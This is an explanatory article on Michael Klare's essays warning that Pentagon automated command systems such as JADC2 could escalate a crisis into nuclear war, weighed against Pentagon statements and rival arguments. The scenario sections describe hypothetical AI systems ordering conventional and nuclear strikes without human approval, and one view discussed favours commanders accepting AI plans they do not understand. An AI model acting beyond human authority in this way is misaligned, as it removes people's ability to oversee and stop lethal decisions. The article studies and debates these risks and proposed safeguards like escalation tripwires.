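# Michael Klare's "Robot Generals" and the Risk That AI Command Systems Escalate a Crisis

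## The two essays, the systems they describe and their reception

"Robot generals" is Michael T. Klare's name for automated systems that take over decisions senior military commanders now make. Klare is professor emeritus of peace and world security studies at Hampshire College in Massachusetts and a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. He is also the defense correspondent for *The Nation*, a left-wing American magazine.

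In an August 2020 essay, Klare argued that the Pentagon's plans for automated command could turn a local clash with China or Russia into a general or nuclear war. He used the phrase "robot generals" again in a July 2023 essay. The two essays are easy to confuse because each appeared under more than one title.

### Publication history

Klare's *Robot Generals: Will They Make Better Decisions Than Humans — Or Worse?* appeared on 25 August 2020 on TomDispatch, Tom Engelhardt's political commentary site. *The Nation* ran the same text on 27 August as *The Pentagon's Next Project: Automated War*.

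The second essay appeared under more than one title. TomDispatch published it as *AI Versus AI: And Human Extinction as Collateral Damage*, below an introduction by Engelhardt with its own heading, "The Military Dangers of AI Are Not Hallucinations". The copy on the site OpEdNews is dated 11 July 2023, so the original appeared that day or shortly before. *The Nation* republished the essay on 17 July as *The Future of AI Is War*.

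Klare's two essays are separate pieces, not editions of the same one. The 2020 essay is mostly about American command systems and how they might misread an enemy. The 2023 essay adds hallucinations (the plausible falsehoods that AI models sometimes produce) and the possibility that American, Russian and Chinese command systems could fight one another.

### JADC2 and ABMS

Command and control is the military term for a commander's authority over forces. In practice it also covers the equipment that lets the commander see what is happening and send orders. Each American service traditionally built its own networks for this, and they could not exchange data. In *Defense Command and Control* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, described the result as a "swivel chair" approach, in which analysts turn from screen to screen, reading data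 off several systems and typing it into another.

Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2, is a Pentagon effort to speed up military decisions. The Pentagon set out its goals in 2019, then widened them in 2023 to include allies and renamed the effort Combined JADC2, or CJADC2. *Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2)* (2022), a Congressional Research Service primer for lawmakers, repeats the Pentagon's comparison with Uber. The ride-hailing app uses the positions of riders and drivers to find the best match, then gives the driver directions. JADC2 would match weapons to targets in roughly the same way. Officials argued that decisions that now take days might have to be made within hours, minutes or even seconds.

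The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command and Control Strategy* (2022) divides command and control into "sense", "make sense" and "act". Sensing means collecting and pooling data from every service's satellites, radars and other sources. Making sense means using software, some of it using machine learning, to turn the data into a picture of the battlefield and the enemy's probable intentions. Acting means that a commander decides and the network carries the order to the units concerned.

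Klare's example in *Robot Generals* was an Army live-fire exercise in Germany in August 2020. Satellite images of presumed Russian positions went to a ground terminal, where a program called Prometheus identified targets. A second program, SHOT, chose the best available weapon for each target and sent the result, with firing coordinates, to the Army's artillery data system, where human commanders could order or decline the strike. Klare doubted that this human decision would matter much in a shooting war, and wrote that the designers "clearly intend" commanders to leave everything to the machines.

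The published documents do not support so categorical a statement, but they leave room for the worry behind it. In its 2022 strategy, the Pentagon treats acting as partly a matter of human judgment. But it also calls for "pre-approved, event-driven" authorities, apparently permissions that commanders settle in advance and that take effect when a given event occurs. The October 2024 requirements, as GAO lists them, include generating courses of action (plans for a commander to choose among) and selecting the best ones, but the list does not specify whether a person or a program selects them. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2022 that some analysts were already asking how much human involvement would remain if decisions had to be made in real time. On paper, then, the Pentagon is buying decision-support software that proposes options for a person to choose from, though it is less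 clear how secure that human role is.

The Advanced Battle Management System, or ABMS, is the Air Force's contribution. In January 2023 GAO described it as a secure communications network that lets commanders and troops share data from the field faster. Klare described it similarly in 2020, as a system that gives pilots fresh data on enemy positions and helps guide their moves. *The Future of AI Is War*, his 2023 essay in The Nation, goes further. It calls the system the "Advanced Battlefield Management System" and says that it offers a menu of attack options and will in time send firing instructions straight to the weapons, "largely bypassing human control". Will Roper, the Air Force acquisition chief whom Klare quotes there, spoke only of a data-exchange tool that "provides options". Roper did joke about calling it Skynet, after the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator*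 films, and Klare emphasized the joke.

Congress was less enthusiastic about ABMS than either man. The Pentagon asked for $302.3 million for the program for fiscal year 2021, and lawmakers approved $158.7 million, partly because they found the growth in funding unjustified.

A larger difficulty is that Klare describes "the JADC2" as one machine that could detect a threat and launch an attack. No such machine exists, and GAO reported that JADC2 is a concept for guiding many separate purchases. A senior Air Force official told the auditors that most people now consider the original slogan, connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter", unrealistic and unhelpful. In February 2024 the Pentagon announced that it had a "minimum viable" version, as Demarest (2024) reported in *Pentagon achieves 'minimum viable' version of CJADC2, Hicks says*. More than a year later, GAO found that the department still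 had no framework for directing spending or measuring progress. Officials at several of the regional and specialist commands could not explain how their own projects fitted in.

That is only partly reassuring, because individual tools can speed up decisions without the full network. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told GAO that tools from one series of experiments had increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. If Klare is right that speed displaces judgment, tools like these can have that effect on their own.

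The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) still treats CJADC2 as a cornerstone of American planning, and the spending continues. In October 2026 the Army gave the defense company Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend the Army's own new command system, NGC2, to more units, starting with I Corps (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). NGC2 is built on Anduril's Lattice software.

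### NC3 and General Hyten's remark

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is older and has a narrower job. It warns American leaders of a nuclear attack and carries any order from the president to the bombers, submarines and missile crews. It must also prevent unauthorized launches. By some estimates it comprises more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025).

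Breaking Defense's *Nuclear C3 Goes All Domain* (2020) outlines the warning chain. Infrared satellites detect the flash of a missile launch and send the data to Strategic Command, which commands the nuclear forces. Strategic Command and Northern Command assess the danger to the United States and recommend a response to the White House. Much of the equipment was antiquated in 2020, and some systems in the missile command centers still used 3.5-inch floppy disks. The chain's data flows were also largely separate from those of the conventional forces.

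Klare's nuclear argument depends on that separation breaking down. His main evidence is a remark in the same article by General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former head of Strategic Command. When the reporter asked whether NC3 would shape JADC2 or the other way round, Hyten answered "Yes". He explained that the two "are intertwined" because NC3 would operate in elements of JADC2, so each had to "inform" the other. But he also said that NC3 would run partly on things separate from JADC2, "because of the unique nature of the nuclear business".

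In context, Hyten was saying that he expected the nuclear and conventional systems to share some networks and pass data in both directions, while some nuclear functions stayed separate. He did not say that software would decide on a launch. In the 2023 essay, Klare quotes "intertwined" and the line about each informing the other, but omits the part about separation. He then writes that the link could give computers "significant control" over the American arsenal. This is his own inference, and it goes well beyond what Hyten said.

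Klare's claim of a link between conventional and nuclear command is well supported. The Department of Defense's 2022 strategy lists integration with NC3 as one of five lines of effort, although the entry is a single sentence that opens with "Where appropriate". In the month the strategy was published, Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the two systems overlapped to a "great extent". According to C4ISRNet, he also testified that nuclear and conventional command had never been fully separate and never would be.

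Klare had handled the point more carefully three years before in *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare, 2020), an article for the Arms Control Association's journal *Arms Control Today*. He reported Hyten's qualification and concluded more narrowly that data from a conventional battle would flow automatically into the computers that assess nuclear threats, and might change the threat assessment and raise the level of alert. This version is easier to defend and does not require a machine with launch authority.

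### The essays among Klare's other writings

Klare (2018) first made the argument in December 2018 in "Alexa, Launch Our Nukes!", published on TomDispatch. *The Nation* shortened the title to *Alexa, Send Nukes*. JADC2 did not yet exist, so he relied on general forecasts of "hyperwar", or combat too fast for people to follow. He also drew on fears that jamming would cut headquarters off from the front. He thought it might be years or even decades before machines replaced people in critical military decisions. By August 2020 he was writing about JADC2 itself, and described the Pentagon as rushing to deploy it.

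The *Arms Control Today* article of April 2020 falls between the two essays and is the most careful version of Klare's case. In it he discusses nuclear command, provides endnotes, and concedes that no plan then under consideration resembled Skynet. In the 2023 essay he describes the same kinds of project as building blocks for a "Skynet-like mega-network". Nothing in the public record of those three years obviously justifies the change. It may be partly due to the readership, since *Arms Control Today* serves specialists and TomDispatch a general audience on the left.

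Klare returned to the subject in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (Arms Control Association, December 2020), which proposed ways to limit the danger. He later focused more on the weapons themselves in pieces for *The Nation*, including *The Pentagon's Rush to Deploy AI-Enabled Weapons Is Going to Kill Us All* (2023) and *The Killer Robots Are Here. It's Time to Be Worried* (2024).

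By March 2026 Klare's emphasis had shifted again. Klare (2026), in *AI Goes to War*, began with the Pentagon's awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and its quarrel with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. He wrote about commercial language models that the Pentagon buys, whereas in 2020 he had written about a command network that defense contractors were building to order. He did not mention JADC2. He still ranked nuclear command as the use of AI "deserving of our greatest concern", and still feared that software would present escalatory options to a president with minutes to choose.

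### Republication and response

Websites that reprint political commentary widely republished both essays. Common Dreams (2020) published the first on the day it appeared, and Asia Times, ZNetwork and Naked Capitalism also ran it. ZNetwork ran the second essay too, and Truthdig published it under another title, *The Dangers of Fighting Wars With AI*. Consortium News published both. On 8 September 2020 a contributor at Mexico's national university posted a summary of the first essay in Spanish.

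Republication shows that editors thought the piece worth their readers' time, not that it was influential, and several of these sites share TomDispatch's politics. Searches for the titles turn up the reprints, the Mexican summary and one critical comment, Yves Smith's short introduction to Naked Capitalism's reprint, *Robot Generals* (2020), which objects that the essay overlooks leadership and morale. The searches found no scholarly reply or response from the Pentagon. Title searches are a poor way to find footnotes, however, so there may be uncounted academic citations.

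The closest thing to a specialist exchange began in March 2019, when Klare published an article in *Arms Control Today* on autonomous weapons and the laws of war. A letter in the next issue, *Keep Human Control Over New Weapons* (2019), praised the article but complained that it omitted the "enormous strategic risks" of using AI in a command role. Klare had raised those risks four months earlier in the Alexa essay, which was written for different readers.

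## Klare's crisis scenarios and the argument for human control

Klare describes the strategic risks of automated command through five imagined crises, two in the 2020 essay and three in the 2023 one. Most are only a few sentences long.

### The scenarios of 2020

In the first scenario in *Robot Generals*, American and Chinese warships clash off Taiwan, or American and Russian patrols clash in one of the Baltic states. People start the clash through a misunderstanding or a local incident, and neither government wants a war. Klare thinks leaders on both sides would normally try to negotiate a cease-fire. Before they can, JADC2 detects an enemy move, classifies it as an imminent risk to allied forces, and launches an all-out attack with planes, missiles and artillery without any officer intervening.

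The other 2020 scenario begins during a conventional war between great powers. One side is close to defeat and may be considering nuclear weapons. Klare notes that American doctrine has always allowed the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near the battlefield, against a massive Russian assault in Europe. Analysts widely assume that Russian doctrine has similar options. In the scenario, JADC2 mistakes enemy moves for preparations to launch and orders American nuclear forces to strike first.

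In this scenario, the machine takes the president's place, which existing policy rules out. The policy requires "the explicit authorization of the President" for any nuclear use. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, quotes it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, part of its 2021 final report.

### The scenarios of 2023

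Klare's 2023 essay in The Nation gives the fullest scenario. A clash in the South China Sea or near Taiwan grows into heavy fighting between air and naval forces, presumably under human commanders. JADC2 then orders intense bombing of bases and command systems in China. China attacks American facilities in return, though Klare does not say whether people or machines order those attacks. JADC2 then makes "a lightning decision" to retaliate with tactical nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war follows.

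Unlike in the 2020 scenarios, where JADC2 misreads the enemy, the software in this story escalates without making a mistake, and Klare does not explain why it would answer conventional attacks with nuclear ones. The bombing of the mainland is easier to believe because human planners might propose it too, and it would be dangerous whoever ordered it. Klare pointed out in his April 2020 *Arms Control Today* article that the major powers are building missiles that might carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and intend them for targets such as radars and command posts. A government under that sort of attack might not know whether it was in a nuclear or a conventional war.

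Klare also imagines a command system that hallucinates an imminent enemy attack and launches a war in response. "Hallucination" is a term for the failings of language models. The target-finding programs of 2020 made a simpler error, mistaking one object for another, but either kind of error could set off this scenario.

In the last scenario, every side has a robot general. JADC2 commands all American forces, the National Defense Control Center in Moscow commands Russia's, and "Multi-Domain Precision Warfare" commands China's. Once the war is under way, people make no decisions. All three systems make errors, and at some point they decide to "win" by using nuclear weapons.

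Klare describes the foreign systems more mildly than this. He writes that the Moscow center, which opened in 2014, gives senior officers guidance, and he concedes that little is publicly known about either country's automation. Multi-Domain Precision Warfare is the Chinese military's name for a way of fighting rather than a machine. In it, AI and sensor networks find weak points in the American forces, and several services strike those points together.

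### Flash crashes and flash wars

Klare expects such a war between machines to resemble the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) reconstructed the crash from trading records in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that sold at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

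High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first. As buyers grew scarce, these firms began selling aggressively too. Trading volume soared, which would have made a program that set its pace by volume sell faster. The futures fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. Then the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds, prices steadied, and the futures rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes. The researchers concluded that high-frequency traders had made the crash worse but had not caused it.

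Regulators responded with circuit breakers. Under the rules described in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), exchanges had to pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes.

Paul Scharre, of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he drew the military parallel, arguing that if armed forces let machines fight at machine speed, an accident could spiral into a "flash war", and that battlefields have no circuit breakers to stop it. CNAS (2021) added that people might lose control over a war's ending as well as its escalation.

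The crash helps Klare's case more than he seems to notice, because people at the fund decided to sell and then left a crude rule to carry out the sale. Their initial control did nothing to stop the slide. A commander relying on the "pre-approved, event-driven" authorities in the Pentagon's 2022 strategy would be in much the same position.

The comparison with automated trading is weaker on speed, because computers complete a trade in milliseconds, while ships take hours or days to move and even fast missiles take minutes. The trading programs also had permission to trade, and two command systems could fall into the same kind of spiral only if both had permission to fire. The warning Klare quotes from Scharre is about autonomous weapons, which attack without a further human order. Klare extends it to command systems.

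In April 2020 Klare had described a version with more steps. Each country's software wrongly classifies the other's moves as signs of an imminent attack. Other computers then order preparations for retaliation, which trigger warnings in the opposing side's software.

### How commanders become superfluous

Behind the scenarios is an argument about what speed does to people in command. It has four steps:

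1. Faster weapons shrink the time for judging a threat, from about 30 minutes to as little as five.
2. Sensors multiply and produce more data than a human staff can absorb in that time.
3. Commanders therefore rely on software to assess the enemy and offer a menu of courses of action.
4. Because they have no time to check the software's work, they end up endorsing what it recommends.

The two figures in the first step are for different weapons. Thirty minutes is roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile. Five minutes, in Klare's April 2020 article, is the shortest flight time of the new regional missiles, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can cover about 500 kilometers in that time. An intercontinental missile is faster but takes longer because it has much farther to go. The time pressure is therefore real for a commander whose radar or headquarters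 is a few hundred kilometers from the launcher, as it might be in the Baltic or around Taiwan. The five-minute figure is much less relevant to a president in Washington who has to judge an attack on the American mainland.

The data problem and the menu are less controversial because both come from the Pentagon's own case for automation. Klare takes the phrase "a menu of viable courses of action" from a 2019 Congressional Research Service summary of Pentagon thinking. The analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went further that year and suggested that a machine might have to direct the nuclear response.

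The argument depends most on the fourth step. Klare supports it by citing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. He quotes a 2018 RAND study in which Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn thought it likely that commanders would rate an AI system's suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers. This is a forecast, and Klare cites no experiment.

### The exercises in Germany and Arizona

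Klare dated the Army's live-fire exercise in Germany to August 2020, but *Delivering an On-Demand Sensor to Shooter Warfighting Capability* (O'Neill, 2020), an article published by the Army, places the firing in February and March. Willie Nelson, who led the space work at Army Futures Command, explained the process to the public in August.

In Nelson's outline, reported in Breaking Defense's *Army Tests New All Domain Kill Chain* (2020), people set the priorities that SHOT uses to match weapons to targets, and they accept or decline the final plan. Nelson mentions no human check in between on the targets that Prometheus finds or the weapons that SHOT picks. It is uncertain how much of this ran during the live firing. O'Neill mentions neither program and describes AI that pairs sensors with weapons in real time as something the Army would work out eventually.

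Nelson's stated aim was for machines to do "dull work, fast" while people stayed in the loop for lethal force, the opposite of the aim Klare attributed to the designers. Klare's better argument is that commanders might not have time to think in a shooting war, whereas in the exercise they had the "mental space" for a moment's thought.

A few months later the Army ran a faster test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, part of its Project Convergence series. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes one engagement. Satellites sent images to a base in Washington State, where Prometheus identified a target. A program called FIRESTORM recommended a long-range gun, operators approved the choice, and the gun fired at a target 40 kilometers away. Army officials said that the time from sensor data to firing order had dropped from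 20 minutes to 20 seconds, depending on the network. Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Project Convergence* (2022) says the sequence "supposedly" took 20 seconds.

Klare quotes that line in the 2023 essay and writes that the computers "issued fire instructions" to the artillery, but he doesn't mention the operators. In Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill* (2020), Brigadier General Ross Coffman insisted that a human had to confirm each target as an enemy or a threat before anyone fired. Asked whether the AI might fire the weapons itself, he said this was "nowhere on the scope". Operators sometimes sent a drone to check what Prometheus had found.

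The timing supports Klare's argument more. Operators could approve a recommendation with a few clicks, and in the engagement that C4ISRNET followed, the orders went out in less time than the shell took to reach its target. The published accounts do not separate the software's share of the 20 seconds from the operators', so nobody outside the Army can tell how long an operator spent deciding. Sending a drone for a second look would presumably take longer than 20 seconds, in which case the Army's quickest engagements did not get the most careful human check.

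However, neither exercise automated a general's decision. An artillery staff chooses which gun to use on a target, and that is a much more limited decision than whether to bomb China. The exercises are evidence of how a human check can shrink, but they do not show a machine taking over strategy.

### Why the software might be wrong

A commander who endorses a machine's plan does harm only if the plan is bad, so Klare needs reasons to expect bad plans. The simplest is that new technology malfunctions in ways that are hard to foresee. The Yuma tests had some ordinary malfunctions. Roque (2020), who watched the September demonstration for the defense publisher Janes, reported multiple misfires. According to Breaking Defense's *Pushing Data 'From Space To Mud'* (2020), the satellite terminal and the artillery software used map coordinates of different lengths, so a soldier had to add a zero by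 hand. Engineers can fix a fault like that once they find it, but spoofing, in which an enemy feeds false signals to the software, is harder to deal with because the enemy will look for new ways to do it.

Klare also argues that software cannot judge intent or context. A sudden movement of enemy troops might be the start of an attack, a bluff or a routine rotation. Human analysts can draw on what they know of the political situation and the people involved, but Klare warns that machines "may assume the worst". This criticism was fair for programs that sorted images and matched guns to targets. It is less obviously true of later language models, which can take in an account of the political situation, though they may not weigh it well.

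Klare also suspects that training would push the software toward alarm, because officers would choose the practice scenarios and officers tend to plan for the worst case. He compares this to facial recognition programs that were trained mostly on pictures of white men and then did badly on Black women. The comparison is reasonable, since skewed examples cause the problem in both cases, but he offers no evidence about the examples used to train the Pentagon's programs. His April 2020 article makes a stronger case. The only real nuclear attacks to learn from are the two bombings of Japan, so developers must rely on war games, which cannot reliably predict what leaders would do.

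Klare's main historical case dates from 26 September 1983. Earlier that month, the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. AI and Faith's *Army of None*, a review of Scharre's book of that name, recounts that Soviet forces feared retaliation and were on high alert. The Soviet satellite warning system then reported an American missile attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, was unsure of the warning and waited before informing his superiors. He eventually told them he believed it was a computer error, and he was right. Klare concludes, "Machines are not capable of such doubts or hesitations."

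That goes too far, because engineers can build a kind of doubt into a warning system by making it wait for a second sensor to confirm the first. The Commission favored using AI for that purpose. One cautious officer also doesn't prove that officers are usually cautious. But Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to judge a reading and report it to his superiors. Decision-support software would do much of that job, so a president could keep the sole right to order a launch and still lose the protection that someone like Petrov provides.

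### Which scenarios survive if people keep the final say

Klare makes a strong claim, that the machine itself orders the strike, and a weaker one, that people keep formal authority while machines shape what those people see and which options they have. He argued the weaker claim in April 2020, when he wrote that humans might keep the final say over nuclear launches while machines did most of the work of assessing the enemy and narrowing down the responses. In the same article, he conceded that no Pentagon plan resembled Skynet or WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in *WarGames*.

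The four-step argument supports only the weaker claim, because a commander who approves a plan without scrutiny still gives the order. But all five scenarios, as Klare wrote them, depend on the stronger claim. Most can be rewritten to put a person in charge, with different results.

| Scenario | Version in which people give the orders | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Clash off Taiwan or in a Baltic state | Software warns of an imminent attack and recommends a large strike. A commander with minutes to decide approves it. | Nearly everything |
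| Mistaken nuclear preparations | Software reports that the enemy is about to launch. The president accepts advice to strike first. | The danger, but advisers and the president must share the mistake |
| Bombing of China, then nuclear weapons | Commanders pick mainland targets from the menu. The president must approve any nuclear strike. | The bombing, while the nuclear step still lacks a reason |
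| Hallucinated attack | Software raises a false alarm, and officers and leaders believe it. | The false alarm, with a chance for someone to catch it |
| Three command systems at war | Officers on each side raise alert levels because of what their software reports. | A slower spiral of alerts, but no flash war |

The clash off Taiwan or in the Baltic is the strongest of the five scenarios, because it happens at close range, where the five-minute figure makes sense, and a regional commander could do great damage with conventional weapons. The scenario of mistaken nuclear preparations fits the argument less well. Leaders warned of preparations rather than missiles in flight would have time to look for other evidence, unless they feared losing their own weapons by waiting.

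### Klare's remedies

In the 2020 essay, Klare asked Congress to question the automation of combat decisions before spending billions more on it. He also urged the leaders of China, Russia and the United States to limit or ban hypersonic missiles and other weapons that leave only minutes for a decision. Such limits would weaken the case for automation by giving commanders more time. They would do little to reduce the volume of data, and Klare had written that cyberattacks move even faster than missiles. In April 2020, he had also called for the three countries to discuss the dangers of automating nuclear command, either in separate talks or, for Washington and Moscow, in their existing talks on strategic stability.

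The 2023 essay adds "automated escalation tripwires", which would block an escalatory move until a human approved it. Klare takes them from the Commission's final report, but according to Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, a group of arms control experts had proposed them to Commission representatives in November 2020, at a meeting organized by the Arms Control Association, where Klare is a fellow. The experts also asked for human control of all nuclear decisions and for talks with Russia and China, and Klare reported that the Commission adopted all of these ideas in some form. The Commission is therefore not an independent source for the tripwires, though its support carries some weight because it otherwise favored military AI and opposed a ban on autonomous weapons.

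A tripwire resembles a stock-market circuit breaker. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has proposed something similar, an automatic limit on what AI systems may do once fighting passes a set intensity. The talks are needed alongside the tripwires partly because a tripwire in an American system would bind only the Americans, whereas a trading halt binds every trader at once, and a government that feared being too slow might switch its tripwire off.

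Tripwires also fit the strong claim better than the weaker one. They would stop a machine from ordering a strike on its own, but they would leave the decision to a hurried commander, whom Klare expects to approve whatever the software recommends. That commander needs more time or a second source of information. Of Klare's specific proposals, only the limits on fast missiles would directly provide either.

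## The case for AI in command and the objections to Klare

Klare wants to limit the missiles that are shortening warning times. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had designed courses on nuclear command for the Air Force, proposed automating the response to address the same problem. The Pentagon holds that software should inform commanders but people should make the decisions. Some scholars doubt that a machine could do a general's job at all.

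### An automated nuclear response

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, wrote that warning times had fallen from hours for the Soviet bombers of the 1950s to about 15 minutes for submarine-launched missiles and perhaps six for a hypersonic cruise missile. In that time, the military must detect the attack, the president must choose a response, and the order must reach the forces. They feared that the existing system was too slow and proposed an alternative in which the president would approve responses in advance for different kinds of attack. Software would then detect an attack, choose the approved response that fitted it, and direct the forces.

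Russia is thought to still operate Perimeter, a partly automatic system that the Soviet Union built to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the leadership. According to one War on the Rocks article, Perimeter hands launch authority to a lower-level official when it detects a nuclear attack and cannot reach the leaders. Lowther and McGiffin's system would have more discretion, because it would assess the attack and select the response itself. Deterrence theory also offers a reason to automate. According to another War on the Rocks article, which draws on Thomas Schelling's idea of a "little black box" that retaliates by itself, an enemy gains less from a war of nerves when the response is more automatic.

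The proposal was more tentative than its title. Automation was one of four options. The others were building forces that could ride out a first strike, striking first on good intelligence, and putting rivals under equal time pressure to bring them to arms control talks. Lowther and McGiffin called AI "no panacea" and conceded that software cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as it learned the board game Go. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019), Lowther complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He argued that people also make mistakes under stress, and that the country has avoided disaster through layers of checks, which an AI system would need too.

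Warning times really are short in at least one case, a cruise missile fired from a ship or submarine near the American coast. But the president has to decide within six minutes only if the United States must respond before the missile lands. Forces that can survive the strike remove much of that pressure, as Lowther and McGiffin's first option implies. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, applies the same reasoning to missiles in silos, since a country without them has no need to launch them on a warning that may be false. Survivable weapons would not solve the problem of a dead president or broken communications, both of which worried Lowther and McGiffin.

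Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea within weeks. He told a conference in September 2019 that he had read the article. "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not,'" he said, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). Klare quoted Lowther and McGiffin at length in his 2020 essay and called their system in essence "a more intelligent version of the doomsday machine", but he left out Shanahan's answer. The proposal shows that serious people had considered automated retaliation, but it is poor evidence of what the Pentagon meant to build.

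### Software that informs, people who decide

Shanahan was generally optimistic about AI. He had run Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to find targets in drone video, and he told the same audience that AI could save lives and help deter war. He expected it to reach command posts before weapons, with people making the final decision to use lethal force. By then the Pentagon usually said "human on the loop", meaning a person who supervises a process, rather than "human in the loop", meaning a person whose approval the process needs.

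The National Security Commission on AI took a similar position in 2021, but it regarded falling behind China in military AI as a danger in itself. It also expected AI to automate "some of the intermediate stages" between finding a target and hitting it, so even this official case for advisory software allowed some steps without a person. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the commission's prediction that networks would eventually pass information to "human operators and machines".

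Andrew Hill of the Army War College and Dustin Blair, an officer at Army Cyber Command, take the argument from competition much further in *Alien Oracles* (2025). They want AI to shape command decisions at the highest levels of war, and they expect its best plans to be the ones commanders understand least. They compare such plans to Ulysses Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg, in which he left his supply lines behind. William Sherman thought the plan was reckless but followed orders, and it succeeded. Hill and Blair argue that a commander who rejects an AI's plan because it is baffling may lose to an enemy who accepts such plans.

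Klare fears that commanders will endorse plans they have not understood. Hill and Blair recommend something close to that, with a safeguard. Several independently built AI systems would work on the same problem, and a plan would reach the commander only if the systems agreed. If they disagreed, a person would try to find out why. Hill and Blair base this on artillery practice, in which crews check firing data independently and correct their aim after the first shot.

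The check would catch some errors, but AI systems that learned from the same histories and war games could easily agree on the same mistake. The artillery comparison is also weak on the most important point, the chance to correct a mistake. A gun crew can see where the first shell lands and adjust, but there may be no second attempt if a plan provokes a nuclear power.

Christopher Ford, a former senior arms control official at the State Department, makes a more modest case. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026) asks whether AI advice would be better than what a president has now. As he understands it, a president warned of a nuclear attack would have minutes to choose from a limited set of prepared plans, with little chance to change them. Software might let the president spare certain cities or add other targets, and see the likely civilian deaths before deciding.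 That could leave more room for moral judgment.

Klare's 2026 article does not mention Ford, but it answers this kind of argument by warning that AI could offer leaders escalatory options. Klare adds that AI might misjudge the attack, and that the choices it offers could discourage leaders from looking for a way out. The dispute depends on how good those choices are. Ford would have the stronger argument if the software reliably included restrained options, or the option of waiting.

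Ford's view is also closer to Klare's than it first appears. He thinks the greater nuclear danger lies in conventional war, where software built to win battles might target a command center that also controls nuclear weapons. The attacker might not intend to threaten those weapons, but the other side might conclude that it had to use them or lose them. This gives a motive for nuclear use that Klare's 2023 scenario of bombing in China lacks, although here frightened leaders in Beijing would make the nuclear decision.

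Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. The most obvious opportunity is better early warning. Shanahan also lists better tracking of an adversary's forces, help with verifying arms control, and safer, more reliable warheads. But he notes that better tracking can give a country more reason to fire first if it expects its submarines or mobile missiles to be found.

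The Texas National Security Review article illustrates a harder problem in early warning with an incident from November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer and caused a false alarm. The article argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, because a realistic tape imitates every sensor. Waiting for a second sensor to confirm the first would not have exposed the error, so someone had to look outside the data.

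Shanahan's own thinking has moved in this direction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he still insists that people must make the launch decision, but treats that as the easy part. His main concern is AI in the systems around nuclear command, such as intelligence sensors and planning tools. Errors there could pass from one system to another and give leaders false confidence in the information they see, and they might not know that AI had shaped it. He considers the language models of 2025 too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for nuclear intelligence analysis, and wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear plans.

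That judgment of the models has become outdated faster than the rest of the article, because even a better model's influence on a briefing can be hidden. Shanahan had come, from inside the Pentagon, to a view very like Klare's narrower warning of April 2020. They differ more over what to do. Klare wants limits on weapons, while Shanahan, who in 2019 disliked even the term "arms control" for AI, asks for studies, war games, public pledges and talks between governments.

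### Doubts that a machine can command

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, object to the assumption that AI will replace commanders. Drawing on economics, they distinguish prediction, meaning filling in missing information, from data and judgment about what matters. Machine learning makes prediction easier, but a decision needs all three. Software can forecast rain, for example, but someone still has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella. As prediction gets easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable, and both are scarce in war.

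*Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, published in The National Interest, predicts that armies that rely on AI will become more complicated, because enemies will corrupt their data and staffs will argue over what goals to set for the software. The result would be more "delays and confusion" rather than the accelerating war Klare describes. This is plausible for a headquarters planning a campaign, but less so for artillery and air targeting, where the American tools have already cut the time from detection to attack.

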